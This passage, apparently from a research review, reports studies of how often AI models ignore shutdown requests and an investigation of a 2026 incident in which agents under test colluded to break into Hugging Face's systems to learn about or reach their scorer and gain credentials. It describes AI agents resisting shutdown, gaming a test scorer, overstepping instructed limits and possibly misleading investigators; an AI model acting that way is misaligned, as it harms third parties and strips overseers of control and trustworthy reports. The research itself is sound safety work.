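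These tests also provide evidence on whether models resist more when shutdown would do more harm to the task. In all three collections, models disobeyed least when told that someone had cancelled the task. On SWE-chat they disobeyed 0.3% of the requests that mentioned a cancellation, compared with 2.7% of the plain orders to stop. We would expect this if models prefer useful work, since stopping loses nothing useful when nobody wants the work any more. We would also expect it if models obey more readily when someone gives a good reason.

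The results on the timing of the request are less consistent. A model that is close to finishing would lose more by stopping than one that has barely begun, at least if unfinished work is worthless, so non-compliance should rise as the work progresses. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 0.3% at the start of the recordings to 1.2% at the end, and more models said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked near the middle and then fell, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. Part of the pattern on Terminal-Bench 2 comes from Qwen 3.8 27B, whose rate dropped from 21.6% to 2.9% as it became less suspicious of the requests.

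Models may have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.788 on average, close to the 0.807 for genuine transcripts from ordinary use. Those from the other two collections scored about 0.95 or higher. Recognising a test is therefore a less likely explanation for the low rate on SWE-chat, although other models' estimates can't establish what the tested models recognised. None of the tests stopped a running program, and the models' commands had no effect.

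### Reading motives from transcripts

Experimenters can change one feature of a test and run it again, but investigators of a real incident have to work from records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of these agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. An early account described one system that had strayed in pursuit of its test objective. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that reports published in August replaced that account.

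One of those reports, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators were two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

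Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI analysis listed every motive it could find in the transcripts:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
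| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining wider access or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis classified about 60% of the agents as motivated mainly by interest in the scorer, and about 30% as motivated mainly by interest in solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

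Much of this fits the preference-and-outcome model. If an agent values a passing score and can't earn one, information about the scorer and access to more systems can help it get one another way. The agents were instructed to use only the intended method, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Most of them continued anyway, so they can't all have misunderstood what people wanted. The blocked tasks in *Instrumental Choices* produced the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

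Other findings fit the model less well. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to get information for the rest. Saying that such an agent valued the group's success saves the model only by changing the preference to fit the behaviour. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it better, but the investigation didn't cover that question. Agents also often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and some joined with little deliberation. Several knowingly risked ending their own runs, so it is hard to credit them with a strong desire to keep running.

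The investigators acknowledge that their findings are uncertain. They had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they didn't have time to check the labels for the 100 agents closely. The analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing. The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The agents' written reasoning is itself only partial evidence of what caused their actions. The finding that the scorer mattered to nearly all of these agents would hold even if a fair number of labels were wrong, but the 60–30 split between main motives is much less reliable.

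### Which explanations are left

Most of the models tested in 2026 stopped almost every time when the request to stop was clearly genuine. This rules out the simplest prediction, that a model with a goal will resist whenever resisting would help. Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the cases where models kept going, because some did so after confirming that a request was valid.

Between these extremes, several explanations remain. A model may prefer to finish its task and weigh that against its instructions. It may have picked up a habit of finishing during training, which would look the same until someone tested it in an unfamiliar situation. It may be acting out a role. It may also have a weak preference for staying on, which these tests would not reliably detect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes a small model choose between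 "keep" and "stop", and describes "keep" as a self-preservation-like response without claiming that the model is motivated by self-preservation.

Every shutdown test in *ShutdownMod* gives the model its goal in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model with unwanted goals from its training might resist shutdown more, and that they haven't tested such models. A fixed set of test requests also can't show how often models would resist in actual use. If a model ignored 0.3% of a million genuine requests, it would ignore 3,000, and the consequences would depend on what it was doing each time.

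The biggest gap concerns what a model does before anyone asks it to shut down. The coffee robot hid the switch so that its owner couldn't turn it off, rather than refusing a request from her. A model that talked its operator out of ever requesting shutdown would get a perfect score on Biyani and colleagues' test, as they acknowledge. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the model's working environment, as Schlatter and colleagues did in the maths quiz, so that researchers can see whether the model tampers with it in advance.
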